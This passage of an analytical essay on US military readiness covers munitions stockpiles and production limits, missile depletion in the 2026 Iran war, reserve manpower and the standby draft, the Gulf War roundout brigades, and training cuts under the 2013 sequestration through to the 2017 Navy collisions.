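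The stockpile also had serious shortages. Of 2,781 types of ammunition, 752 fell short of the requirement. The auditors valued the total shortage at $60 billion, nearly twice the excess and slightly more than the value of all the usable ammunition in the stockpile. The 42 items with the highest unit cost accounted for $32 billion of it. The services considered the shortages manageable because they had substitutes and planned to buy more, and the auditors concluded that the services generally had enough ammunition overall. The $60 billion may overstate the danger, since an older missile can sometimes replace a missing new one. But carbine rounds can't replace missiles, so "enough overall" is a strange conclusion about a stockpile with such large gaps in its most expensive weapons.

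Some cuts were plainly right, such as those to ammunition for guns that had gone out of service. Between 1993 and 1995, the services spent about $185 million on items that another service had in excess. Better sharing could have paid for repairing all the top-priority items that the depots couldn't issue, which would have cost an estimated $99 million.

The cases where "excess" depended on the assumed war are harder to judge. The auditors did not independently verify how the services set their requirements. That is reasonable for an audit, but it makes the $31 billion figure only as reliable as the two-war plan. Old shells may be worth keeping as insurance if they are safe and still fit a gun, but they take up space and inspectors' time that newer ammunition needs. Destroying them is also slow. The largest disposal site disposed of 1,300 tons in a week, for about $1 million. At that pace,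 it would have needed more than five years to clear the 375,000 tons waiting.

Buying less of an item is also less risky if a factory can quickly make more. It does more good if the savings go toward whatever is in short supply, but a cut by Congress doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Factories without spare capacity

At a 1993 dinner later called "the Last Supper", Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry told the heads of the defense companies that the smaller budgets could not support them all and that they should merge or move into other businesses. According to CSIS, the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense fell from 51 to 5, and the number of major subcontractors also fell. The survivors arranged their factories to produce efficiently at peacetime rates, and spare capacity for a war seemed wasteful.

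A factory that can build 500 missiles a year might cost $200 million a year to keep open, plus $1 million in parts and labor for each missile. If the government orders only 100 a year, each missile costs $3 million. A smaller factory that can build 120 a year and costs $60 million to keep open could make the same 100 for $1.6 million each. Replacing the big factory with the small one would save $140 million a year. But if a war used up 1,000 missiles, the small factory would need more than eight years to replace them, compared with two for the big one.

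A country can reasonably give up spare factory capacity if it uses the savings to keep a larger ammunition stock, or keep a small stock if its factories can increase production quickly, but the United States reduced both its stock and its spare capacity.

Companies also had little reason to build capacity on their own. The Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* reports that Pentagon officials have acknowledged the department tended to award short contracts, which left companies unsure whether the work would continue into later years.

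Production can be slow to surge even for a fairly simple product such as the 155 mm artillery shell. After Ukraine's war with Russia drained American stocks, the Pentagon aimed to raise production to 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026), citing an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, reports that the Army was making 36,000 a month in March 2026, up from 14,000. The bottleneck was the shells' steel bodies. The Army had invested $469 million in a new factory for them in Mesquite, Texas, but the contractor adapted machinery for an older shell to save time and had not produced any parts that met the specifications. Three older plants had to make up the difference.

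Some analysts attribute the low stocks more to the design of the weapons than to the budget. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, called the arsenal "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce", as John reported in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (2026). Planned schedules for simpler weapons support his view. According to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, Anduril signed an agreement for a low-cost cruise missile in May 2026 and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027, though it has yet to meet that schedule. The Tomahawk, a more sophisticated cruise missile, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Simpler designs also wouldn't have prevented the small orders of previous decades, since a service can cut a cheap missile from its budget as easily as an expensive one.

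### The war with Iran

CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* cites several unnamed officials as saying that General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned of a shortage in an internal planning document in December 2025. He wrote that two kinds of missile defense interceptor would remain in critically short supply until 2030, according to the officials. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth removed George in April, during the war.

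Both interceptors in George's warning were among the weapons American forces used most heavily. Patriot missiles shoot down aircraft and missiles at lower altitudes. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) interceptors hit ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight, just inside or outside the atmosphere. The Pentagon keeps its stock levels secret, so outsiders estimate them from budget documents and reports of the fighting. The table combines estimates from CSIS with delivery times from *The American Military’s Center of Gravity*, a study by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

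| Missile | Main use | Share of prewar stock used | Months from contract to completed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | Ballistic missile defense | 54–82% | 53 |
| Patriot PAC-3 | Air and missile defense | 46–61% | 42 |
| SM-3 | Missile defense from ships | About one-third | 64 (newest version) |
| SM-6 | Air and missile defense from ships | About one-third | 53 |
| Tomahawk | Long-range attack on land targets | About one-third | 47 |

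The think tank estimated that American forces fired between 190 and 290 of about 355 THAAD interceptors. CBS News gives only the top of that range, about 82%. The think tank also estimated that American forces used about half of the Army's new Precision Strike Missiles. UA.News' *Pentagon Has No Plan to Address Munitions Shortage* cites an August Reuters report that the Army had used "virtually all" of its long-range missiles, including the Precision Strike Missile and its predecessor. The Reuters report might include missiles fired after the think tank's estimate, or one of the estimates might be wrong.

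*Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (Association of Defense Communities, 2026) gives a May 2026 estimate that rebuilding the stocks to their prewar levels could take up to three years, and possibly until 2030 for the Tomahawk. An official told CBS News that THAAD and Patriot stocks would not return to their December 2025 level until 2030, and George had already considered that level too low.

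The war with Iran didn't cause all of the shortages. American forces fired few or none of their long-range anti-ship missiles in that war, yet CSIS expects those stocks to dwindle rapidly in a war with China. Aid to Ukraine explains little of the missile shortage. Only four of the 102 types of equipment that the United States sent there were also used in the air war against Iran. The important exception is the Patriot. Ukraine received about 600 Patriot interceptors, though not all came from American stocks.

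The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CBS News, "Claims of U.S. munitions shortages are false." Hegseth has also said that there is no munitions crisis. According to JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination*, an unnamed official told The Washington Post in July that the United States did not have enough munitions to "safely sustain operations" in a wider war with Iran and that the White House probably didn't know this.

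POGO suggests that both sides could be right, because the United States had enough for the strikes it carried out but may not have enough for the next war. This is partly right. The military still has plenty of kits that turn ordinary bombs into precise ones, so it can keep bombing targets that its aircraft can safely fly over. CSIS thought enough of the scarce missiles remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran.

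Parnell denied that there were shortages, but his denial is hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon said and did. It told Congress in 2025 that it was short of several essential munitions, according to El Español's *La guerra con Irán agrava el déficit de munición de EEUU* (2026). It then raised its request for THAAD interceptors from 37 in fiscal year 2026 to 857 in 2027.

### Replacing a thousand Tomahawks

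By September 2026 American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran, according to the think tank's estimate in John. The Pentagon bought 145 from fiscal 2022 through 2025, by POGO's count, or about 36 a year. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost 28 years. The Pentagon requested 57 for 2026, and buying that many each year would shorten this to between 17 and 18 years.

The Navy could fire so many Tomahawks only because it had been buying them for decades. If 1,000 missiles were about a third of the stock, it started the war with roughly 3,000. POGO reports a "burn rate" of 478% for the Tomahawk, which compares the missiles fired early in the war with the small number likely delivered since 2022, not with the total stock.

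For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested 1,049 Tomahawks, and in August 2026 it signed a $22.9 billion contract with the manufacturer, RTX, to expand production. At the usual pace, the first missiles from that contract will arrive after 34 months, in about June 2029, and a complete batch after 47 months, in July 2030. Until then the Navy will mostly receive missiles from the small orders of earlier years, so the new money will add almost nothing to the stock in 2027, but it will add a great deal in 2030. RTX plans to build more than 1,000 missiles a year, so it could eventually replace 28 years' worth of the old orders in about one year, although foreign customers will get some of the missiles.

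Congress might not provide all of that money. The Pentagon requested 3,203 Patriot interceptors for 2027, but CSIS found that 2,936 of them depended on the $350 billion in mandatory money. The remaining 267 would be fewer than the 341 requested the year before. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee has said that the full $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" and has suggested a smaller one, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*. The Pentagon put very few of its most urgently needed missiles in the ordinary budget, possibly because it expected popular items like the Patriot to help the bill pass.

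### No plan and no office in charge

The defense authorization act for 2025 required the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine munitions again. GAO gave the Pentagon a classified report in September 2026 and released the public version, *DOD Munitions*, on 19 November. The auditors found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to the needs of all the services, and no office responsible for fixing the shortages.

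The Pentagon had groups working on the problem, but they lacked the authority to make decisions and leaders with the power to act, according to Інше ТВ's *Пентагон за Ґегсета не здатний до комплексного планування і ефективного використання мільярдів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the audit. The best known is the Munitions Acceleration Council, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to speed up missile production. El Español reports that it still had no formal charter in late 2026. Congress provided at least $25 billion for munitions in 2025, without a plan showing which weapons most needed the money.

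The auditors also found that the Pentagon did not regularly check its central munitions database against the services' own records, so officials can't be sure how much they would have in a war. Auditors found a similar problem in 1996, when the Army office that stored the ammunition didn't know what the other services needed or what they kept in their own depots. The Pentagon said then that the arrangement was satisfactory. This time it agreed to write a plan, put an office in charge and check its records on a regular schedule. It partly agreed to a fourth recommendation, on managing the data.

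A single office could also help with the problem of services cutting munitions to pay for other things. Each service can trim its missile orders for reasons that make sense in its own budget, but nobody currently has the job of adding up the cuts and comparing the total with the war plans.

The auditors warned that the Pentagon could also end up with too much of some munitions. The Army expanded production of 155 mm shells to make up for shortages that aid to allies had worsened, without working from the Pentagon's total requirement. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the think tank, told CBS News that a war with China would need relatively little artillery and large numbers of air and missile defense interceptors. The Army is still far below its target of 100,000 shells a month, so a glut is not imminent. If it reaches that target, it will make 1.2 million shells a year, and the next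 cut in the requirement could leave many of them surplus, as happened after the Cold War.

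## Reserve manpower and the standby draft

An army at war needs to replace soldiers as well as shells, and it can hold both in reserve. A reserve of soldiers deteriorates faster than a stock of shells because people move house, grow older, forget their training and reach the end of their service obligation.

The American reserve has several layers. National Guard and Army Reserve units train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 38 days, and have their own officers and equipment. The Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) consists of trained people who belong to no unit, most of whom recently left active duty and still owe some years of service. GAO's *Personnel Problems May Hamper Army's Individual Ready Reserve in Wartime* (1983) explains that the Army would use them to bring units up to wartime strength and to replace the first casualties. Standby reservists and retirees are the next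 layer. Finally, the Selective Service System, an independent agency, can draft civilians if Congress and the president authorize it.

Draftees reach units last because they need training. If the first ones report on day 110 of mobilization and train for three months, none will reach a unit before day 200, and the army must replace its losses until then with people it has already trained. A country with a slow draft therefore needs a large Individual Ready Reserve (IRR). In the 1970s the United States let its draft slow down while its IRR shrank.

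### The shrinking pool of former soldiers

The IRR shrank without anyone having to vote to cut it. It is filled by people who leave the Army, so its size depends on how many leave each year and how many years of service they still owe. Suppose an army has 400,000 soldiers who each serve for two years and owe six in total. It releases 200,000 a year with four years left, which produces a pool of 800,000. If the same army switches to four-year enlistments, it releases 100,000 a year with two years left, and its trained reserve falls by three-quarters, to 200,000, even though the army itself is as large as before.

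The US Army's Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) fell from about 700,000 in 1973, when the draft ended, to 168,000 in 1978. The Army was releasing fewer people, mainly because it had become smaller, and part-time units were recruiting more of the veterans. Men drafted for Vietnam had swelled the 1973 figure, so 1964 is a fairer starting point. GAO's *Can the Individual Reserves Fill Mobilization Needs?* (1979) gives 461,000 for 1964 and 177,000 for 1978, a fall of 62%. The active Army and the part-time units together shrank by only about 20%.

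By November 1982 the pool had recovered to about 227,500, but the Army expected to need 456,000 in the first 90 days of a war. The auditors found that about 41,300 of the people on the list could not take early wartime assignments. The Army had no address for 28,800 of them, partly because personnel records could take up to four months to reach the office that kept the list.

The Pentagon had told the Army to raise the share of the Individual Ready Reserve that it expected to report for duty from 70% to 90%. The Army had no address for about 13% of the members, so it could not have reached 90% even if everyone it could write to had reported. GAO also found that the Army's estimates of who would report had no scientific basis.

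Several of the fixes enlarged the reserve pool by changing who was counted in it. Congress extended the six-year obligation to women in 1977 and to recruits aged 26 and over in 1979, and the Pentagon stopped moving people out of the pool for their sixth year. The Pentagon then proposed an eight-year obligation. The auditors objected that the Army gave refresher training to only a few members of the pool, and not in the skills it needed most. They said it first had to show how it would keep the others proficient. The Army had also moved about 4,600 people into the pool after letting them leave active duty early for reasons such as a poor attitude or a lack of self-discipline.

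### Selective Service in deep standby

In 1971, as the end of the draft approached, Congress required the Selective Service System to remain an "active standby organization". The agency was to keep registering young men and classifying them by availability and any claim to deferment, so that it could resume the draft immediately.

President Gerald Ford suspended draft registration by proclamation in March 1975 and promised a new system of periodic registration. The government canceled the planned test of that system and never introduced it. In 1976 the administration judged that the volunteer force was working, and it stopped classifying registrants and supporting local draft boards. The remaining agency, in what officials called "deep standby," made plans and trained reserve officers to restart the draft but had no current list of men to call.

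According to GAO's *What Are the Capabilities of the Selective Service System?* (1978), Selective Service's budget fell from $83.5 million in fiscal year 1973 to $6.3 million in 1978, and its staff fell from about 5,200 to 100. Much of the $77 million annual saving came from no longer drafting anyone. The House Armed Services Committee thought the agency would need $17 million to register and classify men again, so by that estimate deep standby itself saved about $11 million a year.

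The table counts days from the start of mobilization.

| | First draftee | 100,000 draftees | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon requirement before October 1977 | Day 110 | Day 150 | 480,000 by day 230 |
| Agency's estimate of its ability, 1977 | Day 110 | Day 150 | 480,000 by day 230 |
| Pentagon requirement from October 1977 | Day 30 | Day 60 | 650,000 by day 180 |
| Agency's estimate of its ability, 1978 | Day 85 | Day 125 | 480,000 by day 205 |

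By its own estimates, the agency could meet all of the Pentagon's requirements until October 1977, when the Pentagon decided that it would need more people sooner. Nothing had changed at the agency, but from that month the standby draft was hollow because it could not meet the new requirement.

The agency gained 25 days by changing its procedures. For example, it gave draftees 10 days' notice instead of 30 and told the reserve officers who would restart the system to report within three days instead of 30. It could not get much faster without an existing list of names, because it needed 60 days to start registration. To obtain 100,000 draftees, it expected to send 600,000 orders. About 330,000 of the men, most of them students, would get a deferment or postponement, and 70,000 would not show up. Half of the remaining 200,000 would fail the physical, mental or moral standards.

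For fiscal year 1979 the agency proposed a budget of $15.4 million. The administration cut this to about $9.5 million, and Congress provided $7.045 million. The House Appropriations Committee doubted that even $9.5 million would let the agency meet the new requirement without registration, and wanted to wait for a study of how to reorganize the agency. The committee's doubt was reasonable, but its decision left the agency with about the same capability as the year before.

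About 715 National Guard and Reserve officers were supposed to reopen the system. They had practiced parts of the job in classrooms but never the whole job. The agency hadn't settled which offices they would work in, and some officers worried that they would find no clerks, telephones or forms there. The auditors found no evaluation by any administration of how the budget cuts had affected the draft.

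### Nifty Nugget

In October 1978 the Pentagon held Nifty Nugget, the first full-scale simulated mobilization in many years. For 21 days, 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies had to move some 400,000 people and 350,000 tons of ammunition, on paper and computers, to reinforce American forces in Europe. Much of it never arrived, and the United States lost the simulated war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983).

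Many of the failures occurred because plans that worked individually could not be carried out together. War plans for different regions required the same transport aircraft, so planners had to take aircraft from one region to supply another. Nearly a million American civilians had to leave Europe quickly and landed at air bases that were already overloaded. In its report, published in 1980, the Pentagon complained that the president lacked "balanced authorities to mobilize manpower" and that no single document listed his options. Without registration, the government had no quick way to draft anyone.

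Accounts of the exercise have become grimmer over time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Power Projection Shortfall* (1988) describes all 400,000 troops dying within weeks. Military Times' *What is Nifty Nugget?* (2025) reports 400,000 casualties and up to half a million troops who arrived late. In the 1983 account, written while the details were still secret, 400,000 is the number of reinforcements, so later writers may have turned it into a casualty figure.

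The exercise was too easy in one way. The Pentagon tested the draft procedures that would deliver 100,000 people in 125 days, although for the past year it had required that many within 60 days.

### Registration since 1980

The agency next planned to register all the country's young men in a single day after mobilization, using the states' election machinery. When auditors reviewed the plan in 1979, the agency had not formalized its agreements with the states, chosen the sites or arranged to deliver the forms.

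President Carter asked Congress in January 1980 to authorize draft registration for both men and women, but registration resumed that year for men only. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Nifty Nugget exercise with leading directly to the resumption, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran also pushed the government to act. The government also set up an agency to coordinate the movement of troops and supplies, and wrote its first master mobilization plan in more than twenty years.

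The registration list was quick to rebuild. GAO's *Alternatives To Current Draft Registration Program Needed Unless Level Of Compliance Improves* reports that about 93% of eligible men signed up during a two-week registration period in 1980. By July, the director of Selective Service claimed he could deliver 100,000 draftees in 35 days, according to GAO's *Actions To Improve Parts of the Military Manpower Mobilization System Are Underway* (1980). But compliance fell to 70% in 1981, when registration became continuous, and recovered only after publicity about possible prosecutions.

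In 1997 the Selective Service System estimated that after another period of deep standby it would need about 374 days to produce the first draftees and $22.8 million to rebuild itself, according to GAO's *Selective Service* (1997). In 1977, when it was in deep standby, it had claimed 110 days. The later estimate may be more realistic, since the staff of the 1970s had run a draft only a few years before. But the agency also had an interest in making cuts to itself look dangerous.

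The Pentagon had meanwhile relaxed its requirement to a first draftee 193 days after mobilization and 100,000 by day 210. In 2012 GAO reported that the Selective Service System doubted it could meet even this requirement without making the draft less fair, and that the Pentagon had not updated what it needed. By 2020 the Selective Service had a budget of about $26 million a year and stored some 78 million records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2020).

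The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that mobilizing 100,000 conscripts would take about seven months at best. If many people ignored their notices and other problems arose, it could take three and a half years. The best case roughly matches the Pentagon's 210-day requirement, leaving no room for delay.

On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed a defense act that requires the Selective Service System to register men aged 18 to 26 automatically, according to the agency's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026). Until now, men have had to register themselves. Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft-eligible men to begin in December* (2026) reports that the agency sent a proposed rule for review on 30 March 2026 and planned to start in December. The agency's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) predicts a more complete and reliable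 registry. That seems likely, and automatic registration should also end the swings in compliance seen in the early 1980s. It won't by itself supply up-to-date addresses, working draft boards or places to train draftees.

The same act orders a study, modeled on Nifty Nugget, of a war in the Pacific. The Pentagon must estimate, among other things, how many reservists would probably be available in the first 30, 60 and 90 days. In 1983, auditors complained that the Army was guessing at much the same figure.

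### The roundout brigades

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 tested the part-time units. Since its expansion to 16 divisions in the 1970s, the Army had kept more divisions than its full-time soldiers could fill. By 1990 it had 18, and six were complete only with National Guard "roundout" brigades of about 4,000 soldiers each.

Two of the six divisions with a Guard brigade went to the Gulf in August and September, and the Army replaced each one's Guard brigade with another active brigade. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney did not announce the call-up of three roundout brigades, the 48th, 155th and 256th, until 9 November. He said he was "not eager to send units that are not fully ready" (Wyro, 1990, *DoD orders Army Guard combat brigades to active duty*). The general in charge of the Army's forces at home blamed the delay on a law that limited reservists' active duty to 180 days. Congress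 then lifted that limit for combat units.

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who before the crisis had commanded the division that the 48th was meant to complete, called the brigade "combat ready", according to Time. When the three brigades mobilized, one commander reported that his unit needed 28 more days of training, and the other two said 40. After making their own assessments, active Army trainers planned for 91 to 135 days, according to GAO's *Peacetime Training Did Not Adequately Prepare Combat Brigades for Gulf War* (1991).

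The brigades had people and modern tanks, but lacked much of the training they needed to be useful. Nearly 600 soldiers in two of the brigades had to go to school to learn the jobs they already held. Armored vehicles kept breaking down because some turret mechanics were untrained. Some gunners had practiced for years on a range where the targets were always in the same places, so they had little experience finding targets. Supply clerks in one brigade ordered parts for the older M-60 tank, although the brigade had M-1s.

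The auditors also reported that a third of the soldiers were undeployable because of dental problems or incomplete dental records. The problem was less serious than that figure suggests, because a general could waive the rule for soldiers who needed treatment, and in the two brigades that kept separate counts, about a third of these cases involved a missing record, X-ray or examination.

The 48th spent 55 days at the Army's desert training center in California, where units normally stay for 20, according to the Associated Press' *Guard Unit Struggles to Gain Combat Readiness*. The Army declared it ready after 90 days, as the war was ending. The 155th finished its training but never got a decision, the 256th received orders to stand down before it reached the desert, and none of the three went to the Gulf.

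Almost 9,000 active soldiers helped train the three brigades, or about three for every four Guard soldiers. One active division sent so many leaders to help that it could train its own troops only as individuals. The Army never specified what a brigade had to do to pass. The auditors therefore warned against assuming that the next brigade would be ready in 90 days.

### The Guard's reply

The Guard and its defenders objected that the three brigades gave a distorted picture. The Pentagon pointed out that 297 other Army National Guard units, with about 37,000 soldiers, did deploy to the Gulf region. The larger units took an average of 31 days to get there. They included two artillery brigades, the 142nd and 196th, that fought in the war. The National Guard's *Mobilizing for the Storm* says the roundout brigades were still seeking approval when the short war ended.

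Cain (2008) blames the planners for not allowing enough money, training or time. He adds that many active officers did not want to go to war with the Guard brigades and that the Army gave the brigades extra training requirements. GAO's *National Guard* (1998) summarized the auditors' findings again. The National Guard Bureau complained that the letter was incomplete and inaccurate, but the Pentagon's reserve affairs office accepted that its facts were essentially correct.

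The dates support part of the Guard's case. The ground war began on 24 February 1991, more than six months after the first American troops left for Saudi Arabia. If the Army had called up the 48th in mid-August, a 91-day training program would have ended in November, and even a 135-day program would have ended before the new year. The late call-up therefore kept the brigades out of the war at least as much as their poor training did. However, the Army did not know in August that Iraq would give it six months, and its desert training center could not have taken all three brigades at once.

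The Pentagon replied that the brigades were supposed to leave between 30 and 90 days into a crisis, but this does not vindicate the original estimates. Units that needed 28 or 40 days could have met that schedule, but units that needed between 91 and 135 could not. The active brigades that went in their place also did better on almost every objective measure. Other Guard units succeeded, which suggests that the problem was the kind of work these brigades had to do. A tank brigade has to coordinate thousands of people who have little time to practice together, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) suggested that the Army may have expected too much of part-time soldiers.

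Even after postwar reforms, GAO's *Army National Guard* (1995) considered it highly uncertain that the Guard's armored and mechanized brigades could be ready in 90 days, and one model allowed for 154. The Guard's defenders remain confident. After a mostly Floridian infantry brigade trained in the same desert in 2025, National Guard Magazine's *Shock & Awe* (2025) concluded that Guard brigades can match active ones "with the proper leadership, time and resources", but a short-notice war might not provide enough time.

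### What lasts on paper

Laws and offices lasted best. The legal duty to keep a draft ready for "immediate operation" remained in law throughout deep standby, when the Selective Service System needed months to deliver its first draftee. The agency continued with 100 employees, and the Guard brigades kept their names, headquarters and respectable ratings. All of these cost little to keep, and somebody would have had to defend a decision to abolish them.

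A name can stay on a manpower list for decades, but the address beside it may be wrong within a year. The 1980 registration shows that a government can replace a list of untrained civilians in weeks. Replacing a list of trained people takes longer, because the replacements have to be trained first.

Practice and physical fitness declined first, and the monthly reports showed this poorly. The decline became visible when somebody used the units or held an exercise, and exercises help only if they test the current plan.

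Both the IRR and the roundout brigades also depended on a large full-time army, which supplied the former soldiers who filled the IRR and lent the thousands of trainers who prepared the 48th. A state that moved to an automated force would have fewer full-time soldiers to fill either role. Within a few years, most of its former soldiers would have completed their reserve obligation, and a law requiring human fallback units would not replace them.

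## Training cuts and the loss of skill

A brigade that skips its main exercise saves money on fuel, ammunition and transport in the same budget year. It keeps its soldiers and tanks, so nobody has to defend closing a base or ending a production line. At first, the soldiers still remember most of what they learned. The loss of skill becomes visible months later, when they are tested or sent to war.

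In 2013 the United States cut military training abruptly. Congress had failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit, which triggered automatic cuts, called sequestration, under a 2011 law. President Barack Obama ordered them on 1 March, five months into the fiscal year. GAO's *Sequestration* (2015) puts the Pentagon's loss at $37.2 billion, about 7% of the money subject to the cuts. Service members' pay was exempt, and operation and maintenance, which funds training, lost $20.3 billion, or 55% of the Pentagon's loss. A 7.2% cut to a year's operating money amounts to about 12% if it all falls in the last seven months.

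Unspent money from earlier years covered 42% of the cut to procurement, but only about 4% of the cut to operation and maintenance. The services also had to reduce every weapon program within an account by the same percentage, but could choose what to cut from operations. They did not cancel any weapon programs.

The services cut about 5% from the category of the operating budget that covers training and deployments, which was less than some other parts of the budget lost. Odierno (2015), testifying as the Army's chief of staff in *The Impacts of Sequestration on National Defense*, said that funding for the upkeep of Army bases fell 70% below historic levels. The training and deployment cuts fell unevenly because the services protected units that were deploying and took the money from those staying at home. The reserves lost about 9% in this category, compared with 3% for the active forces.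 All four services still sent the forces that commanders overseas requested, so current operations showed little sign of a problem.

### The grounded squadrons

In April 2013 the Air Force announced that its combat units would fly about 45,000 fewer training hours by October (U.S. Air Force, *Air Combat Command stands down units due to budget cuts*, 2013). It grounded 17 of 62 operational squadrons for three months and reduced flying in ten others. The grounded crews used simulators and took classes while their mechanics caught up on inspections.

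The Air Force expected crews to lose their qualification for combat missions after 90 to 120 days without flying and to need 60 to 90 days of training to regain it. *Sequestration's Destructive Decay* (2013), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a stand-down that had no effect on the first day but left more than a dozen squadrons with no meaningful capability by the ninetieth. Officials told the magazine that crews grounded for up to 90 days regain their skills about as quickly as they lost them, but that recovery is slower after longer groundings. Thirteen of the 17 squadrons were grounded for more than 90 days. Air Force officials told GAO that, during the stand-down, the service had only one squadron with the combat training to deploy for an unexpected crisis.

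Air Combat Command initially cut its flying program by $592 million. The Air Force restored $69 million in May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Operations Resume for Combat Air Forces Units* reports that it restored about $208 million more in July, after Congress let it move money between accounts. The final saving was therefore about $315 million.

Recovery took longer than the Air Force had predicted. The magazine expected the squadrons to be fully capable by early November, less than four months after they resumed flying. An Air Force official later told GAO that the squadrons had needed nine months on average to regain pilot proficiency and lost readiness. The original estimate of 60 to 90 days covered only the aircrews. During the recovery, some pilots repeated training they had already completed, and when they deployed they had practiced only the mission they were about to fly.

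General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force chief of staff, said that retraining a squadron costs about two and a half times as much as keeping it trained, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By that ratio, skipping $10 million of training would require $25 million from a later budget. Welsh doubted that the Air Force would get the extra money. He was campaigning against the cuts, so his figure may be high, but even a ratio slightly above one would make the savings temporary.

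The cuts also affected people who hadn't been grounded. The Air Force canceled a course for weapons instructors, the pilots who teach tactics to everyone else. The cancellation left it more than 100 weapons officers short, and it expected trouble filling instructor posts through at least fiscal year 2016.

By contrast, the Marine Corps' Forces Command avoided canceling deployments or major exercises and reported no effect on readiness. The active Marine Corps had lost only $73 million in the training category, compared with $783 million for the active Army.

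### How many brigades were ready

The Army canceled seven of the 14 exercises it had planned for 2013 at its combat training centers, where whole brigades fight realistic mock battles. In October, Odierno told reporters that only two of the Army's 42 combat brigades were ready to fight, and that he hoped to have seven by June.

The count of two ready brigades left out some capable units. According to Breaking Defense's *Sequestration Cuts Leave Army With Only 2 Brigades Ready To Fight* (2013), it probably excluded the 82nd Airborne's on-call brigade, and the brigade in South Korea was also fully funded but unavailable for other wars. Odierno had excluded the brigades in or bound for Afghanistan because they had trained as advisers. He also testified that 85% of brigades had not been ready in fiscal 2013, which would leave about six of 42 ready. The number evidently depended on the date and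 on what he counted.

Gordon Adams, a former Clinton administration budget official, called the claim "strategically meaningless". He said that two wars had given the United States its most ready army in decades, and he told McCleary that no army had ever met Odierno's standard. Odierno and Adams were answering Betts's question "ready for what?" differently. Adams was right that the figure measured little of the Army's readiness for the wars it was then fighting. But Odierno had reason to worry about a larger war, because a brigade that has spent a year advising Afghan soldiers has not practiced coordinating its own tanks, artillery and infantry.

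Some of this loss predated the budget cuts, because a busy force can lose a rarely used skill even when it has plenty of money. Since 2001 many commanders had used their time at the training centers to practice counterinsurgency, so they had little experience of large battles to pass on to junior officers. The Air Force's F-16 squadrons that specialize in attacking air defenses had similarly neglected their specialty during years of supporting ground troops in Afghanistan.

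By January 2015, 23 of the Army's 66 brigades had trained for their core mission. The Army had hoped to have its brigades ready for every kind of operation by fiscal 2019, but canceled exercises and other training cuts delayed this until at least 2020. Odierno told the Senate that the Army would not begin to reach its required readiness until 2023. His forecast assumed that budgets would stay tight and the force would keep shrinking, so the delay can't be attributed to the 2013 cuts alone.

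Odierno also called Army readiness the lowest he had seen in 37 years, a period that included the hollow Army of the 1970s. That comparison is hard to accept because, according to McCleary, about 98% of new soldiers had a high school diploma in 2013, roughly twice the share in 1980. The Army of 2013 was also less hollow, since its chief was publicly announcing which kinds of brigades were unready. It had returned to tiered readiness, funding some brigades and limiting others to squad-level training.

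### Ship officers and the collisions of 2017

The US Navy cut a different kind of training a decade earlier. Until 2003, new surface warfare officers, who run the Navy's surface ships, took a classroom course of several months before joining their first ship. The Navy then replaced the course with computer discs for officers to study aboard ship, on top of their regular duties. This saved money and got new officers to sea sooner, but it left much of the teaching to senior officers who were already busy. In 2012, the Navy introduced a new classroom course of about eight weeks.

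Crews were also getting less practice together. GAO told Congress in September 2017 that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, more than five times the share in early 2015. The Navy grants a certification when a crew has demonstrated a particular skill, such as seamanship. Ships based in the United States had dedicated training periods, but those in Japan were so busy with operations that they had none.

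On 17 June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian accidents, examined both collisions because they involved merchant ships.

The *McCain* crew accidentally transferred steering control to another station and thought they had lost steering. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with different steering equipment. The board's 2019 report gave the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also criticized the ship's touch-screen controls and the use of a backup steering mode that made an accidental transfer possible.

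Training played a smaller part in the board's account of the *Fitzgerald* collision. The destroyer had a duty to give way, but its bridge team did not act early enough. In its 2020 report, the board also blamed poor communication within the ship, the captain's planning, and the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue. The container ship's watch officer was also slow to notice the danger.

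Expired certifications and overworked crews explain both collisions more directly than the training discs introduced in 2003. Destroyer captains in 2017 had normally joined before the Navy dropped the old course, and most of the junior officers had joined after the new one began. The officers who learned from discs were mostly in the middle ranks, though they may have passed on weak habits to the officers below them.

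After the collisions, the Navy tested the ship-handling skills of 164 junior officers. It had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The weakness extended well beyond two crews. But without a similar test from before 2003, nobody can say how much worse these officers were than their predecessors.

### Too little practice in 2026

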